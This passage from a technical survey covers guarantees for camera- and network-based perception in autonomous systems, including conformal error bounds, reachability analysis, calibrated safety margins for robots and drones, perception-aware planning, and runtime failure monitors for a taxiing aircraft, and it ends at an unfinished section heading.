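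In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) obtain such limits from data by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound future ones. They divide the state space into $M$ regions and record complete runs of the system. A run's score in each region is its largest perception error there, and the sorted scores give the region's limit. For all the limits to hold throughout a run with 95% probability, the authors allow each one a failure probability of $5\%/M$. The probability that at least one limit fails is then at most the sum of these, 5%.

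With seven regions, this takes at least 139 runs through each region, far fewer than separate limits for 90 time steps would require. In a later version, Geng and colleagues divide the 5% unequally. A region with large errors might receive 3% and four others 0.5% each, which lowers the highest limit and raises the others only a little. An optimiser places the borders so that the limits are low in regions the system visits often and early in the run, because uncertainty that arises early keeps growing. The optimiser uses different runs from those that set the limits, so the borders are not fitted to the data that set the limits.

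The next step assumes that the perception error never exceeds the limits. A program starts from all permitted initial states and computes the set of states the system could reach at each time step if the error took any value within the limit for the system's current region. The errors in a new run stay within the limits with at least 95% probability, and if they do, the run stays within the computed sets.

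When a set crosses a border between regions, the program must split it and follow each part with its own limit. If every part split in two at each step, there would be 1,024 branches after ten steps. Geng and colleagues keep the number down by grouping nearby branches and enclosing each group in one larger set.

### Results for a mountain car and a racing car

The mountain car is a standard simulated task in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first gain momentum on the opposite slope. A network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the true speed. The researchers trained the network on images of varying contrast but blurred the images during the runs, which made its errors large in some positions.

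Waite and colleagues found that the widest reachable set covered 0.94 of the track's 1.8 units when they used one error limit for all states. Dividing the states into seven equally large regions, each with its own limit, reduced this to 0.20 units, and optimising the seven regions reduced it to 0.115. The best existing method, which varies the limit over time instead of over states, reached 0.225 but needed only a fifth of the computing time.

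The other test system was a simulated racing car, a tenth of full size, that uses a laser scanner to drive around a corner. Most of its perception errors occurred near the corner. Geng and colleagues compared both kinds of limit on both systems, using 2,000 test runs for each:

| System and type of limit | Total size of reachable sets | Widest set, or smallest distance to a wall | Computing time | Test runs within the limits |
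|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 wide | 256 h | 95.2% |
| Mountain car, by time step | 5.51 | 0.177 wide | 48 h | 94.2% |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm away | 213 h | 97.5% |
| Racing car, by time step | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm away | 196 h | 94.6% |

For the mountain car, regional limits reduced the total size by 21%, but they were better than every version of the time-based method only with at least four regions. For the racing car, they improved the area by about 0.5% and the proven distance from the walls by 1 cm. The difference in the share of mountain-car runs within the limits is small enough to be chance. For the racing car, 97.5% of runs stayed within the limits, which suggests that dividing the failure probability among regions makes the limits more cautious than the 95% target requires.

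Merging branches made the racing-car calculation faster but less precise. With at most 25 branches per step, it took 49 hours and proved only that the car would stay at least 9 cm from the wall. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and raised that distance to 21 cm. With at most 500, it took 336 hours and proved no greater distance.

### What happens when the controller changes

The regional limits come from runs in which the controller under analysis steered the system. This avoids closed-loop distribution shift, but the limits apply only to that controller. Waite and colleagues leave using data from a different controller to future work.

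Suppose a network underestimates every offset by 20%, and one region extends from 4 m to 8 m off the line. Under the old controller, the vehicle rarely goes beyond 5 m, so the error limit for the region is about 1 m. If a new controller lets the vehicle reach 7 m, the error grows to 1.4 m, even though the network and the region are the same.

States that no calibration run visited are a greater problem. Geng and colleagues merge each empty region with the neighbour that has the lowest limit. This is reasonable for the old controller, which will seldom enter those regions. A new controller might enter them more often, and the limit there would be the most optimistic one available, with no measurements from the region to support it.

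Engineers can easily recompute the reachable sets for a new controller, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies if they reuse the old limits. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes the same point about its own calibrated threshold and adds a margin for the difference between successive policies.

If a limit on perception error holds at every state in a region, it still holds when the controller changes. With a fully conformant contract or Dean and Recht's uniform bound, engineers only need to prove that the new controller keeps the system inside the region. Establishing such a limit requires far more data, or assumptions about how quickly images change with position.

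Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) encountered a version of this problem with a real quadcopter in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. Their network takes the perceived position of a landing pad and computes a region that should contain the true position. On test data, the region missed the true position less than 0.2% of the time, and a controller that used the region landed safely where a simpler one failed. Most of the perception error arose because the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter were not synchronised. This kind of error probably grows with speed, so the region might miss more often if a controller flies the quadcopter faster than it flew in the training data.

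### Assuming the worst error at every step

Lin and colleagues avoid depending on calibration runs by assuming only that the perception error stays within fixed limits. They then compute the backward reachable tube for the worst errors within those limits, so a starting state counts as safe only if no sequence of such errors can lead from it to failure. The analysis does not depend on how the errors arise, how long they last or which states the controller visits. For TaxiNet, the analysis takes less than 2 seconds per set of limits because it needs no images.

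The limits on perception error are wide enough to contain a chosen share of the errors on test images. With limits that cover up to 99.68% of those errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. At 99.7%, the proof fails for the original controller but succeeds for some with different steering gains. A controller that responds too strongly to the perceived cross-track error overcorrects. One that relies too much on perceived heading can let the aircraft drift off the runway while the heading estimate shows it as aligned.

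For TaxiNet's steering law, assuming the worst error at each moment is hardly more cautious than assuming a constant bias. In the linearised equations, the worst sequence of errors moves an aircraft that starts on the centreline only about 1% further than constant errors at the limits would. With error limits of 4 m and 10°, constant errors could hold the aircraft 9.9 m from the centreline, just short of the 10 m that counts as leaving the runway. The unnecessary caution comes from using the same error limits for all states.

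The 99.68% figure applies to individual images, so it is not the probability of a safe run. If the errors beyond the limits occurred independently and the camera took ten images a second, 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one. Those runs would not necessarily end in an accident, but the proof would not cover them. If the large errors all came from one region where perception is poor, most runs would contain none, but a run that entered the region might contain many in a row.

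Lin and colleagues also studied a simulated lunar rover whose position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction while it drives in the dark. Turning on its headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. Using worst-case analysis, they found many unsafe states that they had missed when simulating 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. The analysis also gave the longest time the rover could safely drive without lights.

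How cautious a safety analysis is depends on its method as well as on the error limits. For a neural-network controller, Lin and colleagues computed sets of unsafe states that were 1.9 to 3.2 times smaller than those from NNV 2.0, an established verification tool that encloses the possible states in simple shapes at every step. Their method still classified more states as unsafe for a neural network that imitated another controller than for the original controller, partly because the imitation was imperfect and partly because the bounds on the network's output were loose.

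Akinwande and colleagues use their learned camera model in the analysis instead of an error limit. They divide the starting states into cells and first search each cell for a failing run. For the cells still unresolved, they bound every image the model could generate, every action the controller could take in response and every state that could follow. The result holds for all starting states in a cell, provided the model covers the real camera's images.

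Designing the controller around the error map can also reduce excess caution. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) estimate an error limit that varies with the state, then optimise the planned path and the feedback together. The robot can then take a path through states where its camera gives better information, and the analysis can use the lower error limits there. They tested the method in simulation and on a small wheeled robot, which drove around obstacles using its onboard camera. The guarantee depends on limits calibrated from data, so it does not hold where the true error exceeds them.

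## Calibrating perception when calibration changes the policy's path

When engineers widen perceived obstacles by a calibrated margin, the robot may take paths that the calibration data do not cover. Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide normally crosses a room through a 1.8 m gap between two chairs. If it widens every perceived chair by 0.7 m on each side, the gap shrinks to 0.4 m and the robot takes a detour. It then sees the chairs from behind, where one partly hides the other.

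One solution is to choose a margin large enough at every position, so that the path no longer matters. Another is to let the path change but limit how much the errors can change with it.

### A margin that holds from every position

Dixit and colleagues worked with a four-legged robot that has to cross a room without hitting chairs. A ready-made network, 3DETR, draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs from depth-camera data. Let $A_i$ be the space that the real chairs fill in room $i$, and $B_{s,i}$ the boxes that the network draws when the robot is in state $s$. The room's score is the smallest margin that works from every state:

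$$U_i = \min\{\,q : A_i \subseteq B_{s,i} + q \ \text{ for all } s\,\}$$

Here $B_{s,i} + q$ means the boxes extended by $q$ on each side. If 0.1 m is enough at 1,999 positions but 0.8 m is necessary at one other, the room's score is 0.8 m. Only chairs in view count towards the score. The planner treats hidden areas as unknown and stays out of them.

Dixit and colleagues built 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs, and scored every room from the same 2,000 sampled positions. They wanted a margin that would suffice in at least 85% of new rooms. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, but it guarantees 85% only on average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. They wanted 99% confidence that the margin from their own set would reach 85%, which by the standard formula requires about the 357th smallest score. The resulting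 margin was 0.75 m.

In a room that scores below the margin, the widened boxes contain every visible chair from every sampled position, so they are large enough whatever route the robot takes through those positions. The 85% is the chance that the robot is in such a room, which the planner doesn't affect. Engineers can therefore change the planner without recalibrating, as long as the new one is safe. A safe planner stays within the space perceived as free and never enters a state from which the robot can't avoid a collision.

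A margin of 0.75 m around every chair would block many routes, so the robot combines its views. It treats a spot as occupied only if the widened boxes have covered it in every view so far. This is sound in a room where the margin is wide enough for every view, because if every box contains the chair, so does their overlap. In any other room, if the boxes miss part of a chair in even one view, the map marks that part as free space permanently, even if later views are correct.

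The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot knows its own position, and that new rooms come from the same source as the calibration rooms. It can easily include sensor errors that depend on position, because they can count as a property of the room, but errors that change over time are harder to include. The guarantee also applies only to the sampled positions. If the 2,000 samples were spread evenly over the floor, they would be about 18 cm apart, so the method could miss failures confined to narrower regions, just as the TaxiNet grid could.

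### What the tests of this margin found

With the all-states margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the alternatives. One alternative, average-case calibration, keeps misdetections below 15% on average over rooms and positions, and it required a margin of only 0.05 m.

Closed-loop distribution shift only partly explains why the average-case margin did badly. Dixit and colleagues counted a misdetection if the map showed any part of a chair as free space at any point in a run. Even if the robot visited exactly the sampled distribution of positions, a 15% miss rate per view would give an 80% chance of at least one miss in ten independent views.

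An experiment with the planner's settings comes closer to isolating the shift. When the goal is out of sight, the planner picks an intermediate target by weighing the cost of reaching it against the distance that would remain. The researchers raised the weight on the remaining distance from 1 to 10 and left the margins alone:

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
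|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average-case | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| All states | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| All states | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The higher weight moved the visited states further from the calibration states, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. With average-case calibration, misdetections became more frequent, but collisions became much rarer. A chair missing from the map does harm only if the robot drives through that spot, so the misdetection rate is not a substitute for the collision rate. Dixit and colleagues write that the shift leads to more collisions under average-case calibration, which this comparison contradicts. If each row represents 100 rooms, as in their main simulation, the rise in misdetections could be due to chance, but the fall in collisions probably isn't. The experiment does show that a single planner setting can change the collision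 rate sevenfold under average-case calibration.

On the real robot, the margins were 0.73 m for all states and 0.02 m for the average case. The researchers tested both in 30 chair layouts. With the larger margin, the robot stayed safe in 90% of trials, and its successful paths were about as long as the baseline's. With the smaller margin, it misdetected a chair in every trial and collided in half of them.

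The two methods clearly differ, but 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true safety rate of about 73% to 98%, so they do not confirm the 85%. The rooms also contained four to eight chairs, compared with one to five in calibration, so strictly they did not come from the same source and the guarantee did not apply to them.

Training the perception network further can reduce the margin, but it uses up data that could be used for calibration. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 of the 400 rooms for further training and the rest for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%. With only 100 scores, the 99% confidence requires using the 94th smallest score instead of the 86th, so the few rooms with the highest scores largely determine the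 margin.

### Adding a bound on the shift

An all-states margin must cover positions that a particular robot may never visit. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) instead calibrate for the current policy and add an allowance for the next policy change. They study errors in predicting other agents' motion, not errors in perception. In their main example, a car plans a path around a pedestrian by predicting where the pedestrian will walk. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new plan changes the prediction errors on which the safety margin depends.

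Their method runs in a loop:

1. Start with a margin $r_0$ that is large enough to be safe, and plan with it.
2. Run the policy many times and record the largest prediction error in each run.
3. Compute $q_j$, the error that a chosen share of runs, say 90%, stays below.
4. Set the next margin to $q_j$ plus a bound on how much the errors can grow under the next policy.
5. Plan with the new margin and return to step 2.

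Step 3 corrects for sample size. With 1,000 runs, a 90% target, and 95% confidence, $q_j$ is the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

Step 4 looks circular, because the bound depends on the next policy, which depends on the next margin. The researchers resolve this with a sensitivity assumption. If the margin changes by 1 m and everything else about a run stays the same, the largest error in that run may change by at most $\kappa$ metres. The number $\kappa$ is the product of how much the planned actions change per metre of margin and how much the errors change with the actions. The next margin must then satisfy

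$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

For $\kappa$ below 1, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j \end{cases}$$

In a simulation of one quadcopter flying among five others, the first margin was 8 m, $\kappa$ was 0.6, and the measured error was about 1.31 m. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 m. It stayed well above 1.31 m because that error came from a policy that kept 8 m away from the other quadcopters. When the measured error exceeds the margin, the rule sets the next margin above the error. With a margin of 1 m, an error of 1.2 m and the same $\kappa$, the next margin is 1.5 m.

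If the sensitivity assumption is true and the planner can find a path with the new margin, each policy from the first update on meets its safety target with the stated confidence, even if the margins never converge.

### When margins settle and when they grow

Let $T(r)$ be the margin that engineers would calculate from unlimited runs of the robot with margin $r$. A margin $r^*$ is self-consistent if $T(r^*) = r^*$. When the robot uses $r^*$, recalibrating on the errors in the states it visits gives $r^*$ again, so neither the margin nor the robot's path changes.

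Suppose that a wider margin keeps a robot further from obstacles, and that its camera's position errors grow with distance. When the current margin is $r$ metres, let the required margin be $T(r) = 0.5 + s\,r$ metres. Engineers start with a margin of zero, measure the required margin, adopt it, and repeat. If $s$ is 0.2, the margins are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.62 m, and they settle at 0.625 m. If $s$ is 1.2, they are 0.5, 1.1, 1.82 and 2.68 m, and they grow without limit because each extra metre of margin adds 1.2 m of error. In a real room, the planner would soon find no path.

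A valid $\kappa$ below 1 rules out such growth, apart from sampling error, because each metre added to the margin raises the required margin by less than a metre. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more and the measured error exceeds the current margin, no new margin satisfies the inequality, because each added metre requires at least another metre to cover the shift.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margins converge to $r^*$ if $\kappa$ is below 1/3 and the quantile estimates become exact. If the estimates instead stay within $C$ of the true quantile, the margin ends up within $C/(1-3\kappa)$ of $r^*$, which is ten times $C$ for $\kappa = 0.3$. Keeping $\kappa$ below 1/3 is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. In the linear example with exact estimates, the update rule converges for any valid $\kappa$ below 1. The quadcopter's margin also settled at about 1 m, although its $\kappa$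 of 0.6 is above the theorem's limit.

Without a bound on the sensitivity, several margins may be self-consistent. For example, a robot might take a well-lit direct route when its margin is below 0.5 m, and on that route it needs only 0.2 m. With a larger margin it has to detour through a dim corridor, where it needs 0.9 m. Both 0.2 m and 0.9 m are then self-consistent. Engineers who start with a large margin for safety would settle at 0.9 m and never collect the data that would justify 0.2 m.

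In the pedestrian simulation, the margin settled at about 0.78 units of distance, and the predictions stayed within it 90% of the time, which was the target. When the researchers recalibrated each time without allowing for the shift, that rate fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin had stabilised. A fixed margin of about 0.54, calibrated once, also failed almost every time. In the quadcopter tests, every method avoided all collisions, probably because the other five quadcopters had learned to keep out of the way.

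### Safety filters and a margin that defeats itself

The June 2026 extension, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, applies the same loop to safety filters. A safety filter changes a controller's proposed action as little as possible to keep the system in a safe set. It relies on a model of the system's motion, and the calibrated margin allows for that model's error.

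In an example from the paper, calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The system has one state variable, $x$, which must not fall below zero. The model assumes that an input $u$ moves $x$ at the rate $u$, but the true rate is $-(1+x)u$, so the input moves $x$ in the opposite direction. During calibration, a fixed input of −0.3 raises $x$, and every run is safe. With two-second runs and a 90% target, the model errors give a margin of about 1.34. A filter with that margin requires an input of at least $1.34 - 0.5x$, which drives $x$ below zero within 1.2 seconds from every starting point.

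The larger margin makes the filter act more strongly, and the model's error grows in proportion to the action. The error exceeds the margin from the start of every new run. Recalibrating on these runs would at least nearly double the margin, and the filter would then act even more strongly. The example is artificial, since few models have the direction of motion wrong, but it shows how margins can grow without limit.

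The paper's simulations showed smaller effects. In a maze with 17 round obstacles, the margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within two rounds. Errors stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% for recalibration without a shift allowance, 66.8% for a single calibration, and a target of 90%. All three methods avoided collisions in every run. For an inverted pendulum, calibrating once kept every run stable, and further rounds hardly changed the margin. With no margin, only 36% of runs met the stability requirement.

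### Several robots at once

In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026), Cherenson and Panagou extended the method to teams of robots. Errors within a team depend on each other, so each mission contributes a single score for each type of robot. For instance, if four of five robots must stay within their limits, the score is the fourth-smallest of their errors. The robots compute the scores and margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

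Two of Cherenson and Panagou's three simulations concern errors in models of motion. In one, six drones shared a load, and the margins allowed for unknown errors in the forces the drones applied. From the system's equations, they derived sensitivities of 0.106 and 0.324 for the two types of drone, and no pair of simulated runs exceeded these values. The final margins covered the errors in 99.93% and 96.11% of missions, against a target of 90%. In the other simulation, ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles. Without the shift allowance, coverage fell below the target after the first update, and more robots collided.

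In the third simulation, which is the closest to perception, drones with cameras and ground robots with laser scanners tracked a moving target. Each camera had random noise and a constant error in direction of up to 0.015 radians, enough to shift the apparent position of a target 50 m away by 0.75 m. A larger margin widened the reported region around the target's estimated position and reduced the weight of new measurements. The method kept coverage above 90%, while recalibration without a shift allowance did not always do so. The robots followed fixed routes, so the margins changed how they processed measurements but not where the cameras went.

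The sensitivity for the camera drones was 11.6, which makes the updates very slow. If nothing but their margin changed, each round would close about 8% of the gap between the margin and the measured error. If the measured error exceeded the margin, the robots would have to go back to their initial margin.

### What cameras would require

Of these four works, only the one by Dixit and colleagues calibrates a perception network on the views a robot might have. To apply the update method to such a network, engineers would first have to show that its errors change gradually as the path changes. Detectors' errors don't always do so, since a network may find a chair from one spot and miss it from another 10 cm away, for example because a table leg hides part of it. In the earlier example of the vehicle that settles 6 m off its line, the error changes by up to 3 m per metre travelled. If each metre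 of margin also moved the path by a metre, $\kappa$ would be 3.

The path must also change gradually with the margin. For the 0.5 m wide robot, the 1.8 m gap closes when the margin reaches 0.65 m, and the path jumps to a different route. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that their smoothness condition holds for convex planning problems with a unique, well-behaved solution, but choosing whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right is not a convex problem. Their slower method compares the actual plans for each candidate margin. It can handle a jump only by adding a large allowance for it, which may leave no acceptable margin.

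A sensitivity bound derived from the equations can be too loose to use. In the safety-filter paper, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the authors suggest estimating it from data instead. For cameras, engineers could simulate the same rooms under the same light with two margins and compare the errors. The largest change in error they observe might still underestimate the sensitivity if a failure occurs only in a narrow range of positions. The bound also accounts only for changes in policy and doesn't cover changes in lighting.

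The loop also needs a safe starting margin, which the all-states method could supply because its margin holds for any safe planner. The margin can then shrink even if $\kappa$ is above 1, as long as engineers have a valid bound. With a starting margin of 0.73 m, a measured error of 0.13 m and a $\kappa$ of 3, the first update would reduce the margin to 0.58 m.

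## Steering away from poor perception and repairing it

A safety margin allows for perception errors but doesn't reduce them. Engineers can also plan paths that avoid places where perception is poor, hand over control when the vehicle reaches one, or retrain the network on data collected there.

### Pricing perception error in metres

An ordinary planner looks for the shortest or fastest path. A perception-aware planner also counts the perception error it expects along the way:

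$$\text{cost} = \text{length} + \lambda \times \text{expected error}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is how many extra metres of travel the planner accepts to avoid one metre of error. Suppose one route is 100 m long with an expected error of 2 m, and another is 120 m long with an expected error of 0.3 m. The planner chooses the longer route if $120 + 0.3\lambda < 100 + 2\lambda$, which holds when $\lambda$ exceeds 20/1.7, or about 11.8. With $\lambda = 10$, the total is 120 for the short route and 123 for the long one. With $\lambda = 15$, the totals are 130 and 124.5.

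The planner needs an error map to do this sum, and the result is only as accurate as the map. If the true error on the long route is 1.5 m instead of 0.3 m, and each metre of error counts as 15 m of driving, the route's total is 142.5 m, and the robot drives 20 m further to reduce its error by half a metre. A planner that compares many routes will also tend to pick those whose error the map underestimates, as it does when length or risk is underestimated.

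### From museum robots to racing drones

Roy and Thrun, in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* (1999), took the idea from ships, which used to stay near the coast because sailors could tell from it where they were. Their planner adds a fourth quantity to the robot's position and heading:

$$s = (x, y, \theta, H)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the robot's belief about its position, which measures how spread out that belief is. Before planning, a program simulates the laser readings at every point of a known map and calculates how each movement is likely to change $H$. The planner then looks for a reasonably short path to the goal that ends with a low $H$.

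The robot in their experiments was Minerva, a tour guide in a Smithsonian museum in 1998. In the museum's large open spaces, a direct path could take the robot too far from the walls for its laser to detect them. The coastal planner first sent the robot towards an obstacle, where it could find its position, and then to the goal. The advantage over the shortest path was greatest when the laser's range was short. A companion paper, *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1999), also accounted for the density of visitors, who can block the sensors.

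Entropy measures uncertainty, not error. If a vehicle is 6 m off its line but confidently perceives itself to be on it, its belief has low entropy and a large error. Roy and Thrun's planner assumes that the belief is a bell curve centred on the true position, although they acknowledge that real robots often have beliefs with several peaks. Their method therefore keeps a robot away from places that offer little information, but not from places where the information is misleading.

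In flight, movement can conflict with the camera's view, because a quadrotor must tilt to accelerate and a camera fixed to it tilts too. Falanga, Foehn and colleagues (2018), in *PAMPC*, optimised the motion and the view together. Their controller is designed to keep a chosen point visible and slow-moving in the image while staying within the motors' limits. In a flight test in *UNSEEN* (2026), a planner without a perception term flew much faster but soon drifted and accumulated large position errors.

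The extra travel time can be small. Qin, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*, planned two laps of a racing course for a drone that finds its position from the corners of the gates it sees. They added a theoretical estimate of the position error to what the planner minimized, which lengthened the planned flight by 5%, from 14.22 to 14.94 s. In simulated flights with the camera in the loop, the success rate rose from 55% to 100%. With only 20 flights, the true success rate could be as low as 86%, but the improvement is too large to be chance. The drone sometimes flew backwards to keep more gates in view.

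Simpler rules had lower success rates, with 71% for keeping the next gate in view and 67% for pointing the camera along the future path. On a smaller real course, pointing the camera along the path produced fewer usable images than planning for speed alone, because the path ahead did not always contain a gate. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position in these real flights, so they tested the quality of the views but not the closed loop.

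### Avoiding places that nobody has mapped

A robot exploring an unknown building starts without an error map. In *Perception-Aware Autonomous Exploration in Feature-Limited Environments*, Shi, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had a drone build one during flight by recording where its camera found distinctive visual features. The drone then chose its next viewpoint by weighing the flight distance, the unexplored space it would see and the known features that would be in view.

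In a simulated space with few features, the drone explored 42.7% of the free space before its position error reached 2 m, compared with 27.1% for a planner that ignored features. At a stricter limit of 1 m, the figures were 32.6% and 22.4%, but with ten runs each, that difference could be chance. A planner that strictly required visible features did worse than the one that ignored them. It tracked features well but stalled after exploring about 40% of the space, even in the better conditions.

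A map like this cannot distinguish a blank wall from a textured wall that the camera has not yet seen, because neither adds any known features. The bonus for unexplored space has to outweigh the resulting preference for familiar places.

Reliability can also lengthen the path by much more than 5%. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) reports that, across 61 test environments, a planner that allows for errors in its map completed 98.4% of missions with a path length of 74.7 m. A baseline without an adjustable safety level completed 65.6%, with a path length of 48.9 m. Lowering the required success rate from 95% to 85% shortened the safer planner's path by only 5 m.

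### Error maps that miss the error

Each of these maps depends on an assumption about what makes perception fail. Qin and colleagues assume that the drone can recognise any gate in view, so their estimate accounts for geometry but not glare. *SCREP* (Han, Lao Beyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that estimates its uncertainty for each pixel, and turns the camera towards the pixels with the lowest uncertainty. In simulation, this reduced position errors by at least 4.9% and orientation errors by at least 30.8% compared with other planners. The method works as long as lower uncertainty means higher accuracy, which Han and colleagues checked in their setting. But TaxiNet's five retrained versions agreed on wrong estimates in some states, so confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy where errors are systematic.

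*DroneDiffusion* (Valuev, Zhura and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of failure in words, such as "a mirror" or "strong light glare". A vision-language model, which matches images with text, marks the parts of each image that fit these phrases. The planner avoids those parts and adds an extra penalty for the least reliable stretch of a path, since a path can be reliable on average and still contain a bad stretch. On images from a real flight, 12.9% of its waypoints fell in unreliable areas, compared with 20.5% for a planner that used only geometry. But its paths were 25% longer than the geometry-only planner's, and 7.8% of them hit something, compared with 6.7%.

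The map was only partly responsible for keeping the planner's waypoints out of unreliable areas. When Valuev and colleagues switched off the planner's separate obstacle avoidance and treated the whole image as reliable, 16.6% of waypoints fell in unreliable areas. With the map, 14.6% did. They also used the same map to score the paths, so the result shows that the drone avoided what the map marked, but not that its perception improved. A hazard missing from the list, such as a painted line that resembles the centreline, would count as fully reliable.

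### A monitor that learns from crashes

A run-time monitor checks the system as it operates. When it predicts trouble, it switches to a fallback, a safer way to control the vehicle. Gupta and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether the aircraft would leave the runway if TaxiNet kept steering. They did not train it to detect images on which the network is likely to be wrong, as many monitors do, because the aircraft can stay on the runway despite some large errors and leave it after small ones.

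They computed 12 backward reachable tubes, covering three runways, two times of day, and clear and cloudy skies. For each tube, they rendered images from 20,000 random states and labelled an image a failure if its state was inside the tube. They then trained an image classifier to predict the label from the image alone. The classifier detected between 90% and 97% of the failure images when tested on two additional runways and in late-afternoon light, which was absent from the training data.

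Chakraborty and colleagues extended this work and raised the average to 98.0%, with 94.3% of all images classified correctly. They then used conformal prediction to choose a stricter alarm threshold, calibrating it only on images that lead to failure so that the monitor would catch 99.5% of such images. With this threshold, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the classifier's score for failure is at least 1.9%. In the tests it caught 99.2% of failure images, but overall accuracy dropped to 89.8%. On one of the new runways, under cloud, about 30% of all images caused false alarms.

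The 99.5% guarantee did not strictly apply to these tests, because the calibration images included neither the evening light nor the new runways. It also covers single images rather than whole runs. The monitor's misses were concentrated near the edge of the tube and in images of yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. In either situation, an aircraft's camera would take many similar images in a row, and the monitor could miss them all.

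Chakraborty and colleagues compared their labels with the states that three other approaches would flag. Prediction errors and disagreement among networks were again poor guides to the unsafe states. SCOD, a method that rates an image as unusual if changing the network's weights would affect its output on that image differently than on the training images, did better. It still missed many unsafe states, particularly on the left half of their map. The comparison uses maps of one system and gives no detection rates for the other methods, so it shows that they fail in some states but not how much worse they are overall.

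The monitor also misses false equilibria on the runway because the tube does. To catch them, engineers would have to label a state as a failure if the aircraft never reaches the centreline from it.

### What a fallback can rely on when the camera is wrong

If the camera's images cause the network to estimate position incorrectly, a fallback must not steer by that estimate or by a filter that has stored earlier estimates. It can use a sensor that fails for different reasons, or take an action that doesn't require knowing the position.

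Chakraborty and colleagues simulated both kinds. One fallback steered by satellite positioning whenever the monitor raised an alarm, which made the tube much smaller. They modelled the satellite error as independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 m in position and 1° in heading. Real satellite errors can persist, for instance when signals reflect off a nearby hangar, so a real fallback might also steer steadily towards the wrong line.

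The other fallback does not need to know the aircraft's position. It slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s each time an image triggers an alarm. This cut the share of states inside the tube from 28.2% to 16.9% in the 2023 study by Gupta and colleagues, and from 25.8% to 14.8% in the extension.

These reductions may be too optimistic for a real aircraft. In the equations used for these tests, the steering command sets the turning rate directly, so a slower aircraft turns more tightly. In the equations of Katz and colleagues, the turning rate is proportional to speed, so at a fixed steering angle a slower aircraft follows the same curve but takes longer. The tubes also cover only the next 8 or 10 seconds, so an aircraft that leaves the runway a little later counts as safe. Stopping from 5 m/s takes longer than that: 500 alarms, or 20 seconds and 50 m at the 25 images per second that the system could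 process.

An aircraft that stops can get stuck. TaxiNet takes over again when the monitor classifies an image as safe, but the camera on a stationary aircraft keeps capturing almost the same image. If that image causes an alarm, true or false, the aircraft stays where it is until the light changes or someone intervenes. This is usually acceptable on a taxiway, but an aircraft on approach cannot stop.

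The monitor also depends on the camera. Because it can recognise a misleading scene from a single image, it can still work after a vehicle has settled at a false equilibrium, when a check on perceived motion detects nothing. But it must already have learned what such a scene looks like.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A controller can also keep using the camera while assuming the estimate may be wrong. In Miao and colleagues' cruise-control simulations, the controller acts on the riskiest state that could have produced each perception output. They get the set of possible states by running a Bayesian neural network repeatedly. Its weights are random, so each run can give a different answer.

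If perception reports a car 30 m ahead and the set of possible distances runs from 18 to 34 m, the controller brakes as if the car were 18 m away. The method needs no alarm or second sensor. It increased driving time by an average of 2.8% compared with perfect perception, and by 1.0% to 4.6% in clear weather, when the cars would have been safe without it.

Miao and colleagues prove that the method keeps the car safe under three conditions. The set must contain the true state, the original controller must be safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last condition suits braking, because braking hard enough for a car 18 m away is also enough for one 34 m away, at least if nobody is close behind. It does not suit steering, because an action that saves a car at the left edge of its lane could push a car at the right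 edge out of it.

The vehicle from the earlier example, with a gain of 0.5 and a false equilibrium 6 m off its line, has this problem. It perceives an offset of zero at 0, 4.5 and 6 m. If the controller always treats a reading of zero as 6 m, a vehicle at 6 m moves to 3 m and escapes the false equilibrium, but a vehicle on its line moves 3 m off the line in the opposite direction. No rule that uses only this output can correct the vehicle at 6 m without disturbing the one on its line.

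The inferred set was also sometimes wrong, as in the 12 scenarios that the method could not rescue. On test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, only about 40% of ten-image sequences would have none. One possible reason is that Miao and colleagues collected their 5,000 training examples with a controller that drove safely, and so would seldom have reached the dangerous states where the set matters most.

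### Retraining on the states the system visits

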